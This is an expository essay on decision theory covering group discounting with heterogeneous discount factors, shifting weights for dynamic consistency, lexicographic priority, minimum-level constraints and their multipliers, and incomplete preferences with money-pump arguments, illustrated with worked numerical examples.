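Adding up utilities is only one way to make a group decision, and Jackson and Yariv asked whether any smooth group utility function could do better. They required the group to prefer one stream to another whenever all its members do, and to satisfy conditions like Koopmans's, which make its utility a discounted sum. Under these requirements, if the members all have different discount factors, the group must adopt one member's preferences.

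To see why, suppose the couple compromise on a discount factor of 0.7. Someone offers to change their shared stream by +48 in the first period, −140 in the second and +100 in the third.

| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (first partner) | 48 − 70 + 25 = **+3** |
| 0.9 (second partner) | 48 − 126 + 81 = **+3** |
| 0.7 (compromise) | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Both partners want the change, one for its early gain and the other for its late gain, but they would refuse it if they judged it by the compromise discount factor.

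Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv construct a voting cycle with three members, so the member with the middle discount factor doesn't decide every vote. The table shows how much each member gains from two changes to a shared stream.

| Discount factor | No change | +1, −6, +6 | +2, −6, +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| 0.5 | **0** | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | **1** | −1 |

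The first and last members prefer the first change to no change. The first two prefer the second change to the first, and the last two prefer no change to the second. Majority voting would therefore take the group from no change to the first change, then to the second, and then back to no change, like the diner with circular pizza preferences.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's condition combines stationarity with *time invariance*, which requires the group to rank future streams by the same rule at every date. Any two of stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency imply the third. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it can be dynamically consistent, but only if it gives up time invariance.

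A group that adds up its members' utilities is dynamically consistent exactly when each member's weight is multiplied each period by that member's own discount factor, apart from rescaling. Pitis found the same rule for objectives. The survey *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* likewise argues for describing a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions, one for each date.

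Millner and Heal point out that shifting weights, which may look unfair to the impatient partner, can also result from giving each partner's lifetime welfare a constant weight. Suppose each partner's welfare includes what they have already enjoyed, with every period discounted back to the start. The past is fixed, so only the future terms affect the couple's decisions, and the impatient partner's future terms are smaller.

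This is easier to accept when people can divide what they have. Suppose the couple receive 10 units in each period, and each partner's utility is the logarithm of their own share. With equal initial weights, the best agreement gives each of them 5 units at first. After one period the impatient partner gets 3.6 and the patient one 6.4, and after five periods they get 0.5 and 9.5. Judged by their initial preferences, any other division would leave at least one of them worse off. According to Jackson and Yariv, Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 2005 that a single agent representing the group will have a changing discount factor if there is enough uncertainty and variety among its members.

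### Choosing for other people in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv tested how people make such choices for others. In a Los Angeles laboratory, 60 subjects each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. The experimenters calculated the payoffs from streams of blue, red and grey tokens, which stood for three successive periods. A member with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. After each round, every subject received the payoff that another subject's choice gave to a random group member. Subjects earned $39 on average, plus $5 for attending.

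In one pair of choices, the first two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 in every case.

| Tokens | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 in the first period | 105 | 105 | 80 | **290** |
| 160 in the second | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 in the second period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in the third | 6 | 130 | 80 | **216** |

The second choice offers the same options as the first, one period later. A subject who maximized the sum would take the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later tokens in the second. More than a third of the subjects did this. Across all such pairs, 75% of the subjects were present-biased and only one subject was consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or showed no single pattern. The published version, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), reports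 the same proportions.

Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the sum, while the others also disliked inequality, most of them only slightly. The experiment is good evidence that people who combine others' payoffs will often favour the patient member when everything is further away. It says little about their own patience, because nobody had to wait for the money and the subjects usually saw present values instead of tokens. (In separate sessions with tokens and discount factors, subjects chose much the same way.)

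The subjects compared immediate and delayed versions of a choice within one session, which tests stationarity. They did not return later to reconsider a plan. A planner who intended to shift the weights over time could give the same answers and still be dynamically consistent.

### Whether the first period should decide

Shifting weights make the agent consistent by making every later choice follow its first-period preferences. After ten periods, play has only 0.3% of the total weight, although a game is still as much fun as it was at the start. Pitis thinks this is a strong reason not to choose a long plan by dynamic consistency alone, because preferences change and people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

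The objection is strongest when later decisions belong to later generations, who had no part in the original plan. It is weaker for the couple, if the impatient partner accepted a smaller share later in return for more at the start. A single person who plays once and then works also benefited from the first period, but she may have new reasons to play ten years later.

One response is to treat every period as a separate decision maker with its own view of the whole future, and add up these views. This doesn't help much if the future is infinite. For the total to be finite, the weights on very late periods must become tiny, so a finite number of early periods will determine nearly everything. Looking only at the long-run average avoids this bias, but among policies that never change, it selects working forever, which is worth 3.00 in every period. Playing once at the start would raise the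 first period's value to 3.20 without lowering the value of any later period.

Pitis proposes two compromises. In the simpler one, the agent resets its weights after a fixed number of periods. In the example, it would play once, work until the reset and then play again. Judged by the agent's preferences in the first period, this loses very little value, because playing once and working for the next 30 periods is already worth about 3.09, whatever happens afterwards.

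The other compromise lets past weights fade gradually. In each period, the new weight on objective i is

η × (old weight × δᵢ/δ) + (1 − η) × (the weight the agent would give it if it started afresh).

The agent keeps to its first plan when η = 1 and starts afresh in every period when η = 0. If δ is 0.9 and the fresh weights stay equal, an agent with η above 0.9 plays once and works from then on. An agent with η between 0.6 and 0.9 plays for longer before it starts working, and one with η below 0.6 always plays.

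Pitis also considers an agent whose tastes change. Over the first ten periods, it gradually replaces its original liking for play with a liking for occasional play. Under the new preference, play is worth 0.5 only after a long enough break, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| η | What the agent does | Value judged from the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 periods, then every 10 | 2.635 |
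| 0.5 | Plays for 3 periods, then every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 periods, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 periods, then plays every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | **3.200** |

With η = 0.98, the agent eventually follows its new tastes, and the first period loses almost nothing. But the agent waits 50 periods for its next game, although its tastes finished changing after ten. The axioms don't determine η, and any value below 1 allows some departures from the original plan. The overall factor δ also affects how fast old weights fade. The theorem doesn't determine δ, and Pitis regards the choice as a question about what the agent ought to value.

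### Giving the distant future a say

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky (1996) proposed axioms for ranking utility streams over long horizons. They exclude a *dictatorship of the present*, in which each strict preference between streams depends only on some finite initial stretch, and a *dictatorship of the future*, in which changes to any finite number of periods make no difference to the ranking.

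Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018), in *Towards a Decomposition for the Future*, discuss a criterion that gives both a say. For a stream that eventually settles at some level, it is

(1 − χ) × (1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) + χ × (the level at which the stream settles),

where χ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the distant future. The factor 1 − δ puts both parts on the same scale.

Suppose a society can have 10 a year for 50 years and nothing afterwards, or 8 a year forever. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the first part of the formula gives 9.2 for the first plan and 8 for the second, so the discounted sum alone favours using everything up. With χ = 0.2, the scores are 7.4 and 8, and the society chooses the sustainable plan.

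The criterion combines two objectives that discount at different rates. The level at which a stream settles stays the same over time, so it behaves like an objective with a discount factor of 1. By Pitis's rule, a society that wanted to stick to its first plan would have to multiply the weight on the discounted part by 0.95 every year. After 50 years, the distant future's share of the weight would rise from 20% to about 76%. If the society instead keeps χ, the distant future's weight, at 0.2, it may abandon its plans.

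Some choices have no best plan under this criterion. Suppose a project costs 50 in the year it starts and adds 1 to every year after that. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains are worth only 19 in the starting year, so each year of delay improves the discounted part. The other part depends only on whether the society ever starts the project. Starting late enough is therefore better than never starting, but whatever year the society picks, the next year is better. If it reconsiders every year and always postpones the project, it will never start.

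## Priority rules and minimum levels instead of weights

Weights, whether fixed or changing, specify how much of one objective is worth how much of another. Some people refuse to specify this. They may instead choose by a rule that one objective always comes first, or that it must never fall below a certain level.

### Absolute priority

*Lexicographic priority* ranks options by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the same first letter. If pay has priority over free time, the four jobs rank A, B, D, C.

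Many moral theories contain a priority rule. Philosopher Michael Huemer's blog post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* gives the example of absolute rights. On some versions, nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, even to save the rest of the world. Many moral theorists also accept that one should save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, a claim that *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) discusses.

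Priority rules violate the continuity axiom. Suppose safety comes first and speed second, and compare a fast journey, a slow journey and a fatal crash. Continuity requires some lottery between the fast journey and the crash to be as good as the slow journey. But if the lottery carries any chance of a crash, it is worse than the slow journey, and if it carries none, it is the fast journey, which is better. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses this argument to show that a single "infinitely bad" outcome is enough to violate continuity.

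### Why no utility function represents it

Even without lotteries, no real-valued utility function represents priority between two objectives that can each take any value from 0 to 1. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot motion planning, proves this for costs. The proof for scores follows.

1. Suppose u represents the ranking. For each x, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so the numbers from u(x, 0) to u(x, 1) form an interval with some length.
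2. If x′ is higher than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1). The interval for x′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for x, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Choose one for each x. The chosen fractions all differ, because the intervals don't overlap.
4. Every number from 0 to 1 would then have a fraction of its own. But one can list all the fractions in a sequence and cannot do this for all the numbers from 0 to 1, so there are not enough fractions.

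The proof uses only two levels of the second objective, so a yes-or-no objective in second place causes the same problem. The proof does require the first objective to vary continuously. If three objectives have whole-number scores from 0 to 9, for example, weights of 100, 10 and 1 combine each option's scores into a three-digit number, and ranking options by that number gives the same order as the priority rule.

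Weights also work for any finite list of options. Let (x\*, y\*) be the scores of the option that priority selects, and give the first objective a weight of W and the second a weight of 1. An option with a lower first score x and a second score y has a lower total exactly when

W > (y − y\*)/(x\* − x).

So W must be positive and exceed the largest of these ratios. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in analysing a way to train language models on two objectives. The bound guarantees only the top choice. To reproduce the whole ranking, W must exceed the corresponding ratio for every pair of options with different first scores.

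Any weight on pay above 4/3 ranks the four jobs the same way as giving pay priority. But if a new job scores (8.9, 9), the weight must exceed 70 to keep A in first place. The closer the new job's pay is to A's, the higher the weight must be, so no weight is high enough for every possible job. The same problem arises on a curved frontier such as the quarter disc's, where giving x priority selects (1, 0) but no weighted sum with a positive weight on y does.

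### Utilities with several entries

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed what remains of expected utility theory without the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy the other three VNM axioms has a utility function whose values are lists of numbers. The agent takes the expected value of each entry and compares the resulting lists lexicographically. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) describes the "lexicographic function spaces" that Hausner and a co-author introduced for such cases.

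For the traveller, we can give the crash a utility of (−1, 0), the slow journey (0, 1) and the fast journey (0, 2). A 1% chance of a crash, with the fast journey otherwise, has an expected utility of (−0.01, 1.98). This is worse than the slow journey's (0, 1), because −0.01 is below 0. The ranking stays the same if we multiply every second entry by a million or add any multiple of the first entry to the second, so there is no exchange rate between the entries.

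In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) keep a single utility by enlarging the number system. Let ε be positive but smaller than every positive ordinary number. The risky journey then has an expected utility of −0.01 + 1.98ε, which is below the slow journey's ε. They prove that any complete preferences between gambles have a utility function of this general kind if the preferences meet a coherence condition that rules out combinations of swaps leading to a sure loss. An agent with priorities can therefore maximize a single utility, but ordinary numbers can't represent it.

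### How the second objective stops counting

Someone with a headache could drive to a pharmacy, but the drive slightly raises the chance that somebody will die. If lives have absolute priority, she must stay at home however bad the headache is. Under this rule, comfort, money and pleasure matter only when two acts carry exactly the same risk of death, which is rare because nearly every act changes that risk a little.

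Razzaq and colleagues encounter this problem in robotics. Their planner samples paths at random, and two paths almost never have exactly the same cost on the first objective, so the second objective, which only breaks ties, almost never affects the choice.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that priority theories are in danger of becoming absurdly demanding, irrelevant or paradoxical. A theory is too demanding if even a one-in-a-billion chance of a death outranks every comfort, and irrelevant to most real choices if only a certain death does. A threshold of 1% avoids both problems, but two acts that each carry an independent risk of 0.6% can then be permitted separately but forbidden together, because their combined risk is about 1.2%.

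Another repair is to treat small differences on the first objective as ties. Suppose differences of up to 0.7 count as ties and the options are X (10, 1), Y (9.5, 2) and Z (9, 3). Y beats X and Z beats Y on the second objective, but X beats Z on the first, so the agent's preferences form a cycle.

Razzaq and colleagues avoid the cycle by comparing each option's first score with the best one available. The agent then chooses Y from the three options, but if X is removed, it switches to Z, even though it would not have chosen X. With two objectives, the agent loses no more than the tolerance on the first, but with three, its choice can be far from the option that strict priority selects. Given (10, 5, 9) and (9.95, 8, 0), strict priority selects the first option. A tolerance of 0.1 keeps both options at the first step and eliminates the first option at the second, so the agent scores 0 on the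 third objective instead of 9.

### Minimum levels and the multiplier

A *minimum-level rule* maximizes one objective while another stays at or above a floor. Suppose a safe option scores (1, 1), a risky option scores (5, 0), and the second objective must average at least 0.5. If the agent takes the risky option with probability p, its average scores are

(1 + 4p, 1 − p).

The floor requires p to be at most 1/2. Since the first score rises with p, the best policy is an even mixture, which scores 3 on the first objective. An agent that couldn't mix would have to take the safe option, which scores only 1.

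The floor implies an exchange rate between the two objectives. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 would let the agent take the risky option 60% of the time, raising its score on the first objective by 0.4, to 3.4. The agent would give up 0.1 on the second objective, so the rate is 4 to 1. Mathematicians call this the *multiplier* of the floor. The agent doesn't choose this rate directly, and it depends on which options are available.

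| Risky option | Best policy with a floor of 0.5 | First score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | even mixture | 3 | 4 |
| (9, 0) | even mixture | 5 | 8 |
| (5, 0.6) | risky option alone | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, the risky option already exceeds the floor, so lowering the floor slightly would not benefit the agent. The multiplier resembles the value of an extra hour in the division of time between work and family, which also changed with the size of the time budget.

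In the first row, the multiplier gives a weighted sum equal to the first score plus 4 times the second. This sum is 5 for the safe option, the risky option and every mixture of the two, so maximizing it does not single out the even mixture. A rate above 4 selects only the safe option, and a rate below 4 selects only the risky one, so no weighted sum selects the even mixture alone. This is consistent with the hyperplane theorem, which guarantees only that the mixture is among the policies with the highest sum.

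*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only random play leaves the opponent no way to profit by changing strategy. Similarly, all the mixtures score equally when the multiplier is used as the weight, but only one meets the second objective's minimum level exactly.

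He also gives an example in which the right action depends on situations that the agent is not in. In a version with different starting probabilities, a machine starts on the left with probability 80% and on the right otherwise. On the right, it scores (1, 1). On the left, it can stay, for (0, 0), or move, for (1, −1). If the second score must average at least 0, the best policy is to move from the left a quarter of the time. If the chance of starting on the left were 60%, it should move two-thirds of the time. But if the machine finds itself on the left and applies the minimum afresh from there, it cannot move at all, so it abandons its plan.

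Priority rules avoid this. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a condition similar to discounting, an agent with priority rules has a policy that never randomizes and is best from every starting position, just as an agent with one ordinary utility does.

### Why a floor on averages breaks independence

With a floor of 0.5 on the second score, the agent prefers the safe option, (1, 1), to the risky one, which averages (5, 0) and so falls below the floor. A coin toss between the safe option and itself still gives (1, 1). A coin toss between the risky option and the safe one averages (3, 0.5), which meets the floor and has a higher first score, so the agent prefers this second toss. This reversal violates independence, because both tosses mix in the same chance of the safe option.

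*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and shows that continuity fails too. The agent prefers the even mixture to the safe option, and the safe option to the risky one. No lottery between the even mixture and the risky option is exactly as good as the safe option, because any extra chance of the risky option takes the average below the floor.

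The reversal matters if the agent applies the floor again after the coin lands. If the coin selects the risky option, the agent is below its floor and wants another toss. If the coin selects the safe option, the agent also wants another toss, because that is worth 3 instead of 1. Like the agent that maximized a product of expected utilities, it can keep tossing forever.

An agent can keep independence by applying the floor to each outcome rather than to the average. If it treats every breach as infinitely bad, it has a priority rule and always takes the safe option. If it subtracts a fixed penalty for each breach, it has an ordinary utility function, and it takes the risky option when the penalty is below 4 and the safe one when it is above 4.

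A limit on an average makes more sense when the choice recurs. A factory allowed to pollute on half its working days can alternate between polluting and clean days, and its total for the year will meet the limit. It has to keep track of the days it has used, but it doesn't need to choose them at random.

### Good enough, and the worst objective

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimize. A *satisficing* agent sets a minimum for every objective and takes the first option that meets them all. A job seeker who requires at least 5 for both pay and free time will accept job D if she hears about it before job B, although B dominates D. This is reasonable if the likely gain doesn't justify searching further. If she already has both offers, accepting D needlessly gives up a point of pay and a point of free time.

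The *worst-objective rule* selects the option whose lowest score is highest. Among the four jobs, it selects B. It can also select an option that lies in a dent in the frontier. From (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), it selects (4, 4), which no weighted sum would select. Razzaq and colleagues note that a weighted version, which minimizes the largest weighted cost, can in principle reach any Pareto-optimal point, though it is hard to tell in advance which weights give which point.

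Maximizing the lowest value requires a common scale, because the agent can't tell which value is lowest until it decides how much pay matches how much free time. The rule is also extreme in that it ranks (4, 4) above (3.9, 100), and it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally unless the agent adds a rule for ties.

### Whether such rules avoid the trade-off

The case for priority rules and minimum levels is strongest where people think some trades are wrong, or where a low score on one value makes the others worthless. Someone who respects an absolute right can rule out the acts that violate it before she maximizes anything. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that an animal's temperature and chemistry have lethal limits, so they think its drives work more like minimum criteria than like quantities to maximize.

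Both cases still involve a trade-off once there is risk. The person who respects rights must decide how likely a violation has to be before she removes an act from her list. An engineer who keeps the load on a bridge below a limit does not know the exact load at which it will collapse, so the limit reflects a judgment about how much risk to accept for how much traffic. Treating the limit as exact also makes choices change abruptly. With a floor of 0.5 on the second objective and no mixing, an agent chooses (1, 0.5) over (100, 0.49). Above the floor, it will give up any amount of the second objective, down to 0.5, for a tiny gain on the first. A penalty that grows steeply near the limit would protect the bridge without this abrupt change.

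Floors also help when people disagree about exchange rates. A committee may agree on a noise limit even if its members can't agree on what quiet is worth. But the limit still implies an exchange rate, and several limits can imply different rates.

Suppose departments A and B each have a safe option that scores (1, 1). A's risky option scores (5, 0) and B's scores (9, 0). If each department must average at least 0.5 on the second objective, both mix their options evenly, and their combined scores are (8, 1). If A takes its safe option and B takes its risky one, the combined scores are (10, 1). The separate floors lose 2 points on the first objective because their multipliers differ. A gives up 4 points for each point it gains on the second objective, while B gives up 8. Robert makes the same mistake when he pays different prices for a life. The committee can avoid it by setting one floor for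 the combined score on the second objective, provided it doesn't mind which department bears the noise.

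## Options that cannot be ranked

A minimum level implies an exchange rate, even if nobody has thought about one. But an agent could also leave its exchange rate open. It might be sure that a point of pay is worth between a third of a point and three points of free time, but have no view about where in that range the right rate lies. It then could not rank some pairs of options, which violates the completeness axiom.

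### The small-improvement argument

In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses a standard example in which someone compares a career in law with a career as a clarinettist. Suppose she thinks hard about both and can't put either first. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that this doesn't make them equally good for her.

1. Neither career is better for her than the other.
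2. The law career with an extra £500 a year is better than the original law career.
3. The law career with an extra £500 a year is not better than the clarinet career.
4. If the original law career and the clarinet career were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the two careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

Premise 2 is hard to deny if she likes money, and premise 4 follows from transitivity. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes that each contain £10 will prefer either one if we add a pound to it. The careers are different, because adding £500 to one doesn't make her prefer it to the other. Most of the dispute is therefore about premises 1 and 3, and about whether they describe the careers or only her uncertainty about them.

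Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that the argument need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably is one only if her preferences are complete. If she has to rank every pair, she must find the two original careers equally good, since neither is better. She must also find the clarinet career at least as good as the better-paid law career. Her preferences then form a circle: the better-paid law career is better than the original one, which is as good as the clarinet career, which is at least as good as the better-paid law career. There is no circle if she can leave pairs unranked.

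Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only that preferences be Suzumura consistent, so they can be incomplete or even intransitive. Suzumura consistency forbids cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next.

### Incomparability, parity, vagueness and ignorance

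Philosophers who accept that the clarinettist's case is possible disagree about how to classify it. Joseph Raz (1986) took such options to be incomparable. On his view, the two careers have no rational ranking, and the clarinettist may choose either.

Ruth Chang (2002) thinks that the careers can be compared, but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only possible results. Her argument starts with a dreadful legal career, clearly worse than the clarinet career, and improves it in tiny steps until it becomes the original law career. She thinks that a tiny improvement in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so the original law career and the clarinet career must be comparable too. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, she concludes that there is a fourth, which she calls *parity*. Critics reply that the argument resembles the ancient puzzle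 of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

John Broome (1997) explained such cases by vagueness. If we line up law careers from worst to best, the clarinet career is better than those at the bottom and worse than those at the top. He argued that for law careers in between, it is neither true nor false that the law career is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Premise 1 is then not quite true, because it isn't false that one of the careers is better.

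The simplest explanation is that one career is better for her and she doesn't know which. She should then find out more, perhaps by spending a summer in a law firm, and be willing to give something up to do so. Chang answers with a case in which there is little to find out. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. She judges the same of the coffee and a slightly more fragrant cup of tea. It would be odd to insist that she is mistaken about which she enjoys more. Ignorance surely explains part of the difficulty with careers, though, because nobody can sample two whole working lives.

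### A set of utility functions

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and studied the theory without it. Under suitable conditions, an agent that can't rank some options still has a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whatever it prefers. But the function also gives different numbers to options the agent can't rank, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from the numbers.

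Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) solved this problem by using several utility functions. If an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. If some functions give X a higher expected utility and others give Y a higher one, the agent does not rank the two options.

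Suppose option A scores (3, 1) on two objectives, A+ scores (3.5, 1.5) and B scores (1, 3). Each of the agent's utility functions is a weighted sum of the two scores. The weight on the first objective can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the two weights add up to 1, so the agent's exchange rate between the objectives lies between 1/3 and 3.

| Option | Weight of 1/4 | Weight of 1/2 | Weight of 3/4 |
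|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A+ (3.5, 1.5) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B (1, 3) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

A+ scores 0.5 higher than A at every weight, so the agent prefers A+ to A. B scores higher than both at a weight of 1/4 and lower than both at 3/4, so the agent can't rank B against either. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

A larger improvement, of more than 1 point on both of A's scores, would make A beat B at every weight. The size of the improvement needed depends on how undecided the agent is about the weights. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent still couldn't rank A against B, but it would prefer A+ to B. With a single weight, its preferences would be complete. If it allowed every weight from 0 to 1, it would prefer one option to another only when the first dominates the second.

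The set of functions suits some readings of the clarinettist's case better than others. On Broome's view, each function could be one way of making "better for her" precise. If she just doesn't know her true ranking, each function is a candidate for it. But she could then put the candidates on a common scale and average them, weighted by their probabilities, which would give her a complete ranking.

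Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause a new difficulty when there is risk. Suppose gamble G gives A+ if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, while gamble H gives B on heads and A on tails. Both offer an even chance of B, but G offers A+ where H offers only A. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses two principles that conflict here. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of outcomes it prefers, so the agent must prefer G. Under Statewise Maximality, the agent need not prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which it prefers the first gamble's outcome. The agent therefore need not prefer G to H, because it has no preference between A+ and B if the coin lands heads, or between B and A if it lands tails.

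An agent that follows Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok has to prefer G, because G's expected utility is 0.25 higher under every function. This seems right if the agent cares only about what it is likely to get. The rival principle depends on comparing the gambles separately for each side of the coin, which hides that G is the same gamble with a better prize.

### Maximal and optimal options

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two meanings of "best". An option is *maximal* if the agent prefers no available option to it. An option is *optimal* if the agent finds it at least as good as every available option. When preferences are complete, the maximal and optimal options are the same. But if the options are A, A+ and B, then both A+ and B are maximal and none of the three is optimal.

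In Sen's usage, maximizing means choosing a maximal option, which is one that no available option is better than. An optimal option must be at least as good as every other. His example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If the ass can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and starving is worse than eating from either. An agent that can't rank some of its options can therefore maximize in Sen's sense without maximizing any single function. Choosing a Pareto-optimal option is the special case in which the agent prefers one option to another only when the first dominates the second.

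Maximality can be too permissive. Suppose the agent can have A, B or a compromise that scores (1.9, 1.9). The agent prefers neither A nor B to the compromise, so the compromise is maximal. Yet at every weight either A or B has a utility of at least 2, while the compromise has 1.9. The compromise lies in a dent in the frontier, so a coin toss between A and B would beat it too. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which excludes the compromise because it permits an option only if it comes first on at least one of the agent's functions.

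Economists often reply that the agent has to choose something, and that its choice reveals a ranking. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, calls this circular unless the ranking also predicts the agent's next choice. He imagines an agent that wants both income and love but cannot express the value of one in terms of the other. He also describes how chess players judge a position by such things as the number of pieces, control of the centre and time on the clock, and trade these off differently in different positions.

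The chess example is weaker than the first. A player who wants only to win will value the centre more in positions where it helps more. Income and love are harder to treat as means to a single goal, because someone can want each for its own sake.

### The money pump

A series of choices between options that the agent can't rank can leave it worse off, even if each choice seems harmless. Suppose the agent has A+ and somebody offers B in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may accept. The other party then offers A for B, and again the agent may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A, which is half a point worse than A+ on both objectives.

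This is the kind of loss that *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* attributes to inconsistent exchange rates. The agent gave up 2.5 points of the first objective for 1.5 points of the second, then gave up 2 points of the second objective for 2 points of the first. No single exchange rate makes both swaps worthwhile.

The diner with circular pizza preferences preferred every new slice to the last and so had a reason to accept each offer. The agent with gaps, by contrast, could have refused either swap without acting against its preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson calls this type of money pump *non-forcing*. He agrees that it makes a poor swindle, because the agent may keep B, and the swindler may not gain from swapping B for A+.

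Gustafsson nevertheless thinks that rationality requires complete preferences. His argument begins with the two swaps.

1. An agent that knows which offers are coming is irrational if it ends up with A when it could have kept A+.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational but the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. Exchanging B for A is not irrational. A+ is no longer available by then, and only the options that remain should matter.
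4. So exchanging A+ for B is irrational. What the agent actually does later can't change this, so the exchange is irrational even if the agent would have kept B.

The agent should therefore not give up an option if doing so might leave it with a worse version of that option and can't lead to anything it prefers. This precaution protects it from the two swaps but exposes it to a longer series of offers. The agent again starts with A+ and knows all the offers in advance.

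| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it gets (3.25, 1.25) | it receives offer 2 |
| 2 | it gets A, (3, 1) | it receives offer 3 |
| 3 | it gets B, (1, 3) | it receives offer 4 |
| 4 | it gets (0.9, 2.9) | it keeps A+, (3.5, 1.5) |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it can't rank the two results, so it might take (0.9, 2.9). Because (0.9, 2.9) is worse than B, and refusing B can't lead to anything it prefers to B, it will accept B at offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between A and B, and the agent might take A. Because A is worse than (3.25, 1.25), and refusing (3.25, 1.25) can't lead to anything it prefers, it accepts the first offer, although it could have kept A+ by refusing all four.

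This time the agent's principles force the loss. Gustafsson concludes that the gaps themselves are irrational. He doesn't think complete preferences are impossible for our minds, because they require only the ability to rank two options if one compares them, much as a pocket calculator can work out any sum without storing them all.

### Remembering what one turned down

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and later discussions, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies the one in step 3. He thinks an agent can let its earlier refusals guide it, and should never settle for something it likes less than an option it has turned down.

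An agent with this policy can exchange A+ for B, but will then refuse to exchange B for A. It can also safely refuse (3.25, 1.25), the first of the four offers. After that, it won't take A at offer 2, and if it turns down B, it won't take (0.9, 2.9) at offer 4. It can only end up with B or A+, and neither is worse than (3.25, 1.25).

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley states a more general version, which he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Under this rule, the agent must refuse the first of the four offers because A+ is available and better.

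The policy never makes the agent choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance what options it will have. Suppose the agent has turned down A+ and the policy now excludes A. The agent would have to choose against its preferences only if the remaining option were worse than A. But that option would then also be worse than A+, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up A+ for a choice between two worse options.

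Gustafsson objects that an option turned down earlier is a sunk cost and should not matter. The objection is strong against people who let the past overrule their preferences, such as someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. It is much weaker here, because the agent has no preference between B and A and uses its memory only to settle a choice that its preferences leave open. A drawback of the policy is that the agent has to remember what it has refused.

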